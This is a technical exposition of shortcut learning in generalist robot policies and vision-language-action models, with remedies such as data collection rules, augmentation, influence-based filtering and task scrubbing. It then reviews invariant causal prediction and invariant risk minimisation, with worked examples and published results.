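Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this failure in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the part of the collection called Bridge. Instead, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part, RT-1. Presumably the simulated scene looked like the ones in RT-1.

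To find out how the collection encourages this, they analysed 27 of its sub-datasets. They took the first image of each recording and used pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is then

diversity = 1 / (average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²) over pairs of its images a and b),

where a larger t means that two images must be closer together to count as similar. Disparity uses the same formula, but with a and b from different sub-datasets.

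The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. At small t, disparity between the robot sub-datasets was lower than between ordinary image datasets, because nearly all of them show indoor tabletops. At large t it was higher, because few images in one sub-dataset closely resembled any image in another. The collection is therefore a set of tight clusters that lie near each other but rarely overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Only 165 of the 182,158 task descriptions appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

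### How strong the link is

The strength of the link between scene and task can be calculated for a simple case. Let u be the task and v the scene, and pool two sub-datasets of equal size that have no tasks or scenes in common. Assume that task and scene are independent within each. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, so n equally likely values have an entropy of log₂ n. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits that the scene reveals about the task. Xing and colleagues normalise it as

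2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if task and scene are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The derivation has three steps:

1. Each task occurs in only one sub-dataset. The uncertainty about the task is therefore one bit for which sub-dataset it comes from, plus the average uncertainty within a sub-dataset: H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2. The same holds for H(v).
2. The scene also reveals the sub-dataset, but it reveals nothing more about the task, because the two are independent within each sub-dataset. So I(u, v) = 1 bit.
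3. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

normalised mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

In the banana and watermelon example, nothing varies within a laboratory, so C = 0 and the result is 1. If each laboratory had four equally likely tasks and four equally likely scenes, each entropy would be 2 bits, C would be 8, and the result would be 4/12, or one third. Despite this diversity, the robot could still get one bit of information about the task from the scene, enough to narrow eight tasks down to four. It would need two more bits to identify the task, and it couldn't get those from the scene.

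*APT* (2026) explains that if the scene leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction can achieve a training loss within ε of the best possible. When C = 0, ε is zero, so training does not reward the policy for using the instruction.

Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link. Let K be the share of examples whose task also occurs in the other sub-dataset, plus the share whose scene does, added up over both sub-datasets. K runs from 0 to 4, and Xing and colleagues derive the bound

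normalised mutual information ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

With no overlap this gives the earlier formula, and with full overlap (K = 4) the bound is zero.

But the bound is too optimistic, because it depends only on whether values are shared, not on how often each occurs. Suppose both laboratories use both cameras and both fruits, and each chooses the camera and the fruit independently. The first uses the left camera 90% of the time and bananas 90% of the time, and the second uses each 10% of the time. K is 4, so the bound is zero. Yet in the pooled data the camera matches the fruit 82% of the time, and the normalised mutual information is about 0.32. The link disappears if either the tasks or the scenes occur in the same proportions in both laboratories.

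### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm had to move a bowl to a plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction defined the task, and the camera's viewpoint was the nuisance variable. Each of the two sub-datasets paired a different range of viewpoints with a different set of starting positions, and the tests swapped these pairings.

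The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions, and two vision-language-action models (VLAs), MiniVLA and π₀. A VLA turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and is usually built on a model already trained on images and text. With little diversity and large disparity, all three policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening each range of viewpoints or moving the two ranges closer together reduced reliance on the shortcut and eventually raised success above zero. More varied bowl positions also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy. As conditions improved, the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the task, so a policy that never succeeds may no longer be relying on the shortcut.

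More variety can also reduce success. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero. If each viewpoint counts as a single value, this change raised the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task from about 0.46 to 1.

The researchers fine-tuned π₀ on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, seen from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, seen from the right. Both bags were on the table each time. With the cameras swapped, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. People who watched the videos scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none, and the average was 0.6. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%.

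This "bridge" data only had to remove part of the correlation. If it made up half of each sub-dataset, for example, the normalised mutual information would have fallen from 1 to 0.4. Even then, a policy that uses only the camera view can't predict when to move the third object, so training now penalises it for ignoring the instruction. The extra demonstrations may also have improved the robot's general skill, and the test used only ten trials per condition.

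### Rules for collecting demonstrations

The theory and experiments suggest four rules:

- **Vary the scene within each laboratory, independently of the task.** Changing the camera or background whenever the task changes creates a new link. This can happen by accident: in one sub-dataset from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around, while the robot worked through its tasks in blocks.
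- **Match proportions across laboratories.** If every laboratory uses the same mix of viewpoints and backgrounds, each can specialise in its own tasks without creating a link.
- **Record bridge data** if the laboratories can't share everything. One task performed in every scene is a cheap start.
- **Hold constant what nobody can vary properly.** A camera that never moves can't predict the task, although the robot may then fail when someone moves it.

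Even two factors with many values can have too many combinations to record. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, studied which combinations to choose. They first trained six robot models on data that tied two parts of the instruction together, then gave them impossible instructions. If a robot was told to grasp a blue cup but saw only a blue star and a red cup, its choice showed whether it followed colour or object type. The models usually followed colour, and they tended to neglect the verb and the size.

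Their collection plan arranges the combinations in a grid, with one factor along each side. It records the diagonal and the cells next to it, so that most values of one factor appear with more than one value of the other, and adds a line of cells for each neglected factor. They compared this plan with choosing combinations at random and with an L-shaped plan that changes one factor at a time. Each of the three real-robot tasks had 16 possible instructions, and every policy learned from 100 demonstrations.

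| Task | L-shaped plan | Random choice | Plan of Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns (colour and position) | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Pizza (position and object) | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cup (verb and colour) | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

Each figure comes from 48 trials, so individual comparisons are rough, but the ranking was the same in every task. In the bun task, the plan also did much better than spreading 100 demonstrations over all 16 combinations, which left too few demonstrations of each. In one simulated test that varied verb and size, the plan did worse than random choice, with 51% success against 68%.

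Engineers should retest every combination after each round of data collection, including those that worked before. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that extra demonstrations in one region of the grid sometimes reduced performance in another.

### Editing the recordings

Engineers who cannot collect new data can edit the images they have, a technique called data augmentation. In the experiment with the two bags, Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to redraw every picture from the other camera's position. This reduced the shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised the success rate from 20% to 55%. The redrawn images helped less than real bridge data but required no new demonstrations.

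Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes. Their software cuts the target object out of each image, fills in the background, and pastes in an object from the other sub-dataset. It then puts the original object back elsewhere in the image as a distraction. They tested this on a robot trained to move a banana seen from the left on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon seen from the right on a bare table. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not judge the method by task success, because clean cutting and pasting is difficult, so the result shows only that the robot followed instructions better.

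An edited image is useful only if the recorded movement is still correct for it. A grip that works on a banana may not work on a watermelon. When a robot has several cameras, editing each video separately can also put the object in inconsistent positions. *Pose6DAug* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing a three-dimensional model of the new object along the original object's path, then drawing it for every camera. On a real robot, training on these images more than doubled the original policy's success rate.

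Editing can also introduce a new shortcut, since a network may learn to recognise pasted edges or blurred backgrounds. If a policy does well on edited images but still follows the scene in unedited ones, it has probably learned such a shortcut. Xing and colleagues have not tried their edits on all of Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and these editing flaws could be serious problems.

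### Removing the demonstrations that cause failures

Another option is to change how much each demonstration counts. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each one affects the robot's success. If J is the robot's expected score, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the influence of demonstration ξ is the rate at which J changes as training gives ξ slightly more weight:

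influence(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ℓ(ξ) is the imitation loss on that demonstration, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. In practice, engineers run the trained robot several times and estimate how much more likely each demonstration made each action the robot took. They add these estimates to the demonstration's influence score if the run succeeded and subtract them if it failed. CUPID then keeps the demonstrations with the highest influence and removes the rest, which amounts to giving each one a weight of one or zero.

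One experiment tested this on a spurious correlation. A robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. The 120 demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but not on each background:

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

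In tests on a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. CUPID then removed half of the demonstrations, which mainly weakened the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. A robot trained on the rest succeeded in 84%.

Two other methods of choosing demonstrations did not solve the problem. One trained a classifier to distinguish successful from failed runs. Since the failures involved a book on top, the classifier associated failure with that book instead of the background, and removing demonstrations with a book on top would strengthen the misleading correlation. The other method selected consistent, predictable demonstrations, and so favoured the horizontal pulls.

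CUPID needs test runs in which the shortcut fails. If Agia and colleagues had tested only books standing alone on white backgrounds, the robot would have rarely failed and the harmful demonstrations would have looked helpful. The estimates are also noisy. The ranking of demonstrations settled after about 25 to 50 runs on two simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. A ranking that still changes with each new run is not ready to use. Engineers also have to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and on one simulated task removing almost any of them reduced the success rate.

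The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy, which is a problem for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut a 50-task calculation from 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours by compressing the gradients. It also ranks each demonstration by its effect on its own task and on the others, so that the selection doesn't neglect some tasks. On six real-robot tasks, a model trained on two thirds of the demonstrations selected this way succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 60% for one trained on all of them and 50% for one trained on a random two thirds. These experiments measured general performance, so it remains unclear whether the faster method also finds spurious correlations.

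### Task scrubbing

A third approach changes the training rather than the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) first compared VLAs trained on the same two LIBERO tasks, where each task had its own viewpoint. The small model SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while the larger π₀ took it almost every time when the viewpoints were far apart. The dataset is therefore not the only cause of the shortcut.

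They also developed a measure, the action margin, that predicts this behaviour without running the robot. It uses h, the network's internal state just before it produces an action, for a recorded image paired with the wrong instruction:

action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

c_task is the average state for the training examples with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average state for those with the same scene. The margin is −1 if the state matches the instructed task exactly and +1 if it matches the task that usually goes with the scene. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot took the shortcut. Engineers could use it to choose a model before any robot trials, although Gerigk and colleagues validated it on only one pair of tasks.

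Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the network's visual features. Training minimises

L = L_action + w × L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its importance. The classifier learns to reduce L_task, but the training procedure reverses the gradient before it reaches the visual part of the network, which therefore learns to increase the error. The instruction bypasses the classifier and remains a reliable guide to the task.

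The table gives results before and after scrubbing. The swapped tests paired each instruction with the other task's scene.

| Model and misleading cue | Success in swapped tests | Shortcut rate | Success in ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, viewpoint | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅, viewpoint | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π₀, background | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
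| π₀.₅, background | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA-V1 on a real robot, cup colour and background | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

After scrubbing, a newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to use the instruction instead of these features because they keep changing during training and are therefore unreliable. Penalising attention to the image was less effective and left π₀ with a shortcut rate of 68%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses a related method that trains an encoder to separate the task from the visual setting.

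Signs that scrubbing has gone wrong include lower success in ordinary tests, as happened with π₀.₅, and results that vary between training runs. With the viewpoint cue, scrubbing worked in two of π₀.₅'s three runs, but the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The researchers used swapped tests to choose w, and the best value ranged from 0.175 to 12 across models and tasks. Engineers who can't run such tests have no reliable way to set it. All the experiments involved just two tasks, so it is unclear how well scrubbing works with hundreds, especially where the scene legitimately helps to identify what the robot should do.

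A robot can follow its instructions and still rely on another shortcut, the location of objects in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three, including π₀ and π₀.₅, responded to the new instruction but usually reached for the place where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection from the instruction to the actions in π₀.₅, so that the instruction could affect the actions only through the image, the robot reached a moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. Tests after scrubbing should therefore move the requested object as well as swap scenes and instructions.

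## Learning what stays the same across several environments

When data is pooled from several laboratories, a record of which laboratory each example came from can help expose a shortcut, though engineers often discard it. A correlation that reflects how one laboratory works will probably be stronger or weaker elsewhere, while the relation between a causal variable and the right output should stay the same. Researchers therefore treat each source as a separate environment and look for an invariant predictor, whose relation to the target is the same in all of them.

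Suppose the car's driving data came from two cities. Daylight matches traffic 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other, and the traffic sensor is right 80% of the time in both. A policy trained on either city, or on both together, would still follow daylight. But only daylight's reliability changes between the cities, which is a reason to prefer the sensor. This comparison doesn't require anyone to control the daylight or suspect it beforehand.

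### A linear example

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and s differs between environments. Like the barometer reading, X₂ is a by-product of the target and not a confounder in the strict sense.

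A least-squares fit on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(1 + s) and X₂ a weight of s/(1 + s). Y differs from X₁ by noise of variance s and from X₂ by noise of variance 1, so the fit relies more on X₂ as s grows. A fit on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 for any s.

| | s = 1 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on X₁ and X₂, fitted together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Weight on X₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.95 |
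| Weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with both inputs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared error with X₁ alone | 1 | 9 |

At s = 9, ignoring X₂ makes the training error ten times larger. Now suppose the sign of X₂ reverses in deployment, so that X₂ = −Y + noise. The rule 0.1X₁ + 0.9X₂ then misses Y by

1.8X₁ + 1.9 × (noise in Y) − 0.9 × (noise in X₂),

which has a mean square of 3.24 × 9 + 3.61 × 9 + 0.81, or about 62.5. The error of the rule that uses only X₁ is still 9.

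Pooling the two environments doesn't help. An equal mixture gives X₁ a weight of 1/6 and X₂ a weight of 5/6, and any other mixture also gives X₂ a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. A learner has to compare the environments to detect that the weights differ.

### Testing every subset of variables

Invariant causal prediction makes this comparison with statistical tests. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, describe the procedure as follows:

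1. Take every subset of the candidate inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the same regression, with the same distribution of errors, fits the target in every environment.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

Step 3 matters because a subset can pass by luck. Change the linear example so that the variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 9 in the other, while the noise in Y and in X₂ always has variance 1. With unlimited data, the tests come out like this:

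| Inputs | Variance of X₁ is 1 | Variance of X₁ is 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 10 | Fails |
| X₁ | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Passes |
| X₂ | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.91 | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Passes |

The pair passes only because nothing has yet changed the way Y produces X₂. X₁ is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method returns X₁.

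If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method returns is a real cause. This is because the set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. If it passes, it must contain every variable common to all passing subsets, and those are the variables the method returns.

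Because of this caution, the method often returns few causes or none. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the answer is empty. The same would happen with the two cities if traffic were heavy half the time in both, because the target alone would then look stable. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the causes in a linear system with Gaussian noise if, for example, every variable other than the target has an environment that shifts it. Changing just one direct cause of the target is generally enough to reveal them all if every other direct cause also affects that one.

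Two requirements limit its use for trained policies. First, the method needs a short list of meaningful inputs, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional variable, so it can't work directly on pixels. Screening the variables first or limiting the size of the subsets reduces the number to test. Second, the environments must not change the target's own mechanism, including its noise. The original linear example violates this requirement because the noise in Y has variance s, so even the correct subset, X₁, fails when its error rises from 1 to 9.

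### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to cope with changing noise and with inputs such as images. It learns a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective has two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

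subject to w being the best possible final layer for Φ in every environment e.

In the original linear example, a representation that keeps only X₁ meets the condition, because the best weight is 1 in every environment. One that keeps both inputs in full does not, because the best weights differ between environments. A representation that keeps nothing also meets the condition, but always predicting zero has an error of 18 at s = 9, so the outer level selects X₁. With squared error, the condition requires only that the average of Y for given features be the same in every environment, so the spread around that average can change.

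Unlike invariant causal prediction, this method chooses the most accurate predictor that meets the condition. In the example with fixed noise, it would use X₁ and X₂ together, because their error is 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. If the sign of X₂ reversed in an environment where X₁ has variance 9, the error of the combined predictor would rise to 11.5, while X₁ alone would still have an error of 1.

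Solving one optimisation problem inside another is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In this version, known as IRMv1, Φ is the whole network and training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero, so the penalty is positive. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

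For the rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the original linear example, the slope works out as

2 × [b² + s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b)].

The pooled rule, with a = 1/6 and b = 5/6, has a slope of about +1.1 at s = 1 and −1.1 at s = 9. Its predictions are too large in one environment and too small in the other, but the two slopes cancel in the pooled data. The slope is zero at both values of s only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments are therefore enough to eliminate every rule except the one that uses X₁ alone and the useless one that always predicts zero.

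Arjovsky and colleagues also built a task from handwritten digits, in which a network must classify each digit as below 5 or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

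In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this test to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and solved it exactly. Ordinary training produces a rule that follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. The two-level objective leads to a rule that follows shape and does equally well in every environment, as does the penalty when training enforces it strictly.

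### Nuisance variables that look stable together

These examples have only one nuisance variable. With several, a learner may be able to combine unstable variables into one that looks stable. Suppose two nuisance variables have equal, independent noise, and their average strengths for a positive label are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another, with the signs reversed for a negative label. Each variable changes between environments, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both. A network that used the sum would meet the invariance condition but fail in a new environment where both signs were reversed. Training on a third environment with strengths of 2 and 1 would reveal that the sum is unstable, because its strength there would be 3.

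Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. They assume unlimited data, two classes, Gaussian features and inputs that mix those features linearly. If there are more environments than nuisance dimensions, the method finds the correct invariant predictor except in degenerate cases. With an equal number or fewer, some predictor that uses nuisance features meets the condition and has a lower training error than the correct one, so the method selects the wrong predictor even when it solves its objective perfectly. In some cases, even a predictor that uses only nuisance features has a lower training error than the correct one.

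Images could contain hundreds of nuisance dimensions, but few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient, but their experiments used simple shortcuts that they varied deliberately.

The penalty can also fail for networks that compute nonlinear functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly on inputs typical of the training environments and uses the nuisance features on all others. Its penalty is almost zero because the faulty behaviour affects only a tiny share of the training data. In a moderately different environment, nearly every input is unlike those typical of training, so the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, but the penalty does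 little to prevent it.

### What the penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty can also allow a rule that is clearly not invariant, even with one nuisance variable. They changed the two-input version so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives half the mean squared error, with labels of +1 and −1.

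| Predictor | Training environments | Colour right only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (truly invariant) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best predictor with zero penalty | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor with zero penalty did worse than ordinary training because it relied on colour even more. When shape and colour both indicate +1, it predicts 0.96, but the true average is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The penalty is positive only if multiplying all the predictions by the same number would reduce the error in at least one environment. That would not help here, because the predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second.

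Adding environments does not necessarily help. The method produces the same predictor however many are added, as long as colour indicates the wrong label less than 28% of the time in each. Neural networks trained on coloured digits with these settings did not do quite as badly as the exact solution, but the penalty no longer gave them an advantage over ordinary training.

Finite data causes another difficulty, because estimated correlations are never exactly equal across environments. In one example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, and the only rule that still met the strict condition was one that always predicted zero. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose it. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings partly by performance in the reversed test environment,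 which an engineer would not normally have.

Large networks can make the penalty uninformative. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training error is at most δ, the squared slope in every training environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. They instead square the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel, and give extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty. They report better results than earlier versions of the method on synthetic data and four image datasets. But the extra weight can only amplify differences already present in the training environments.

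### Several versions of one world

In reinforcement learning, an agent can train in several versions of the same world. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) assumes that these versions share the same underlying states, effects of actions and rewards, and differ only in how the states look to the agent. It also assumes that each observation can come from only one state, which rules out the car with the unreliable traffic sensor, because that car can observe the same thing in heavy and light traffic. A family of worlds that meets these assumptions is a block Markov decision process. A robot that washes dishes in kitchens with different wallpaper would fit this description.

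An agent needs more than the direct causes of its reward. In a standard task, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Their speeds matter too, because they determine the next position and angle. The linear version of the method therefore works backwards:

1. Use invariant causal prediction to find the variables that cause the reward.
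2. Treat each variable found as a new target, and look for the variables one step earlier that cause it.
3. Repeat until no new variables appear.

With n variables, each test uses a stricter threshold of α/n to limit the chance of an error anywhere in the chain. Zhang and colleagues prove that the full set of these direct and indirect causes is enough to predict future rewards in every environment. In a small experiment with three variables, a model using only the two selected variables had no error in new environments. A model fitted to all three had errors that grew as the irrelevant variable moved further from its usual values.

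One method for images trains an encoder to divide each observation into a shared part and a part specific to the environment. The shared part must predict the reward, and the two parts together must predict the next observation. The method also trains a classifier to identify the environment from the shared part, and trains the encoder to make that classification fail.

Zhang and colleagues tested this version with two training environments and ten random seeds:

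- **Background colour.** A model of a simulated running robot predicted its movements better against new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation improved very slowly and was hard to tune.
- **Camera angle.** An imitator's error on a new camera angle still grew during training, but more slowly than with pooled or single-environment training.
- **Misleading copies of the state.** In the cart-and-pole task, they added noise to the true state and gave the agent clean copies of it, multiplied by 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. When the multiplier was 3, performance fell much less than with pooled training or invariant risk minimisation.

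These are mild changes to simple tasks. The classifier could also remove something useful. Arjovsky and colleagues note, in criticizing related methods, that a causal variable can have a different distribution in each environment, as X₁ does in the linear example. If an agent moved faster in one environment than in another, for instance, hiding which environment it was in might require hiding its speed. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case, since their environments differed only in what the agent observed.

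### How different the environments must be

Counting environments is not enough, because ten nearly identical ones reveal little more than one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by a number γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average value of a nuisance feature. Suppose the data has d dimensions, k of them invariant, and there are E environments. In a linear model where the label affects the nuisance features differently in each environment, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

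k(d − k) / (E × γ²).

With fewer than about half that number of examples, no method can recover the invariant features reliably. With more than about twice that number, the best method's error falls steadily as the data grows. Halving γ quadruples the data required, and if the environments don't differ at all in their nuisance features, no amount of data is enough. Adding environments reduces the number of examples needed from each one but not the total, unless the new environments also raise γ.

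The formula also requires the environments to differ in every nuisance direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. This matches Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, which is one more than the number of nuisance dimensions.

Even when the data is sufficient, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search could find from a moderate amount of data, but that no efficient algorithm could. The construction needs only two environments. The result depends on an explicit assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few variables. They motivate this assumption with related conjectures but do not derive it from them. The result also concerns the worst case, and they list several kinds of structure that make the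 search easy, such as nuisance features whose correlations with the label clearly change between environments.

In synthetic data with 20 features, four of them invariant, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Exhaustive search is feasible here because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20. In related tests, raising diversity (γ) from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as much data increased that share from 70% to 100%.

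Their evidence from images is harder to interpret. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy with invariant risk minimisation rose from 61% with no diversity to 84% with high diversity. Ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so the more diverse data was probably easier for any method. Invariant risk minimisation was also seven points ahead with no diversity, when there were no differences between environments to use, so at least part of its advantage must come from something other than comparing environments.

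### Tests on text

The clearest recent successes come from text classifiers trained in environments that researchers built to expose a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with IRMv1 on three tasks: judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. The researchers created shortcuts by inserting a telltale word determined by the label, by letting a hidden variable influence both the label and the text, or by selecting examples in which a feature of the text happened to match the label.

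Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and was reversed at test time. The table gives test accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRMv1.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

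IRMv1 improved accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but reduced it by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data similar to the training data. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between training environments was often enough for IRMv1 to help, and larger differences generally helped more.

Two further tests used more natural shortcuts. One used biographies labelled by profession, where gender correlates with the job. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and mislabelled a quarter of them. When the stereotype was reversed, IRMv1 raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where a model is more likely to rely on gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most difficult pair, IRMv1 reached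 only 47%.

The other test inserted "Morgan Freeman" into some positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into some negative ones. A strong penalty (λ = 100) raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) slightly improved overall test accuracy, but the model kept much of its reliance on the names. The names probably carry some real information about sentiment from the language model's earlier training, so ignoring them would reduce accuracy more than ignoring an arbitrary word would.

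These experiments avoid two of the main objections to the method. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, which left little capacity to fit the data perfectly and make the penalty vanish. They also chose environments in which the shortcut's strength clearly differed. Earlier work that they review found little benefit when the environments were different genres of text, and on broad benchmarks the method has no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

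### Checking the environments before training

Engineers first have to divide the data into environments, and how they do it matters. A random split produces environments that differ only by chance. A split on the target, or on something the target affects, can create new correlations and destroy the stable relation. Peters and colleagues show that it is safe to split on a variable the target can't influence, such as one fixed before the target. For driving data, that could be the city or the season. Engineers should also keep each example's environment label when they shuffle the data, because the methods can't recover the differences between environments without it.

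The next step is to measure how much the environments differ. Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then taking the range:

range = highest correlation − lowest correlation.

If heavy and light traffic are equally common in both cities, daylight's correlation with traffic is 0.9 in one and 0.7 in the other, a range of 0.2. The sensor's correlation is 0.6 in both, a range of zero. With 1,000 examples from each city, chance would typically produce a range of about 0.03 for the sensor, so daylight's larger range would be easy to detect.

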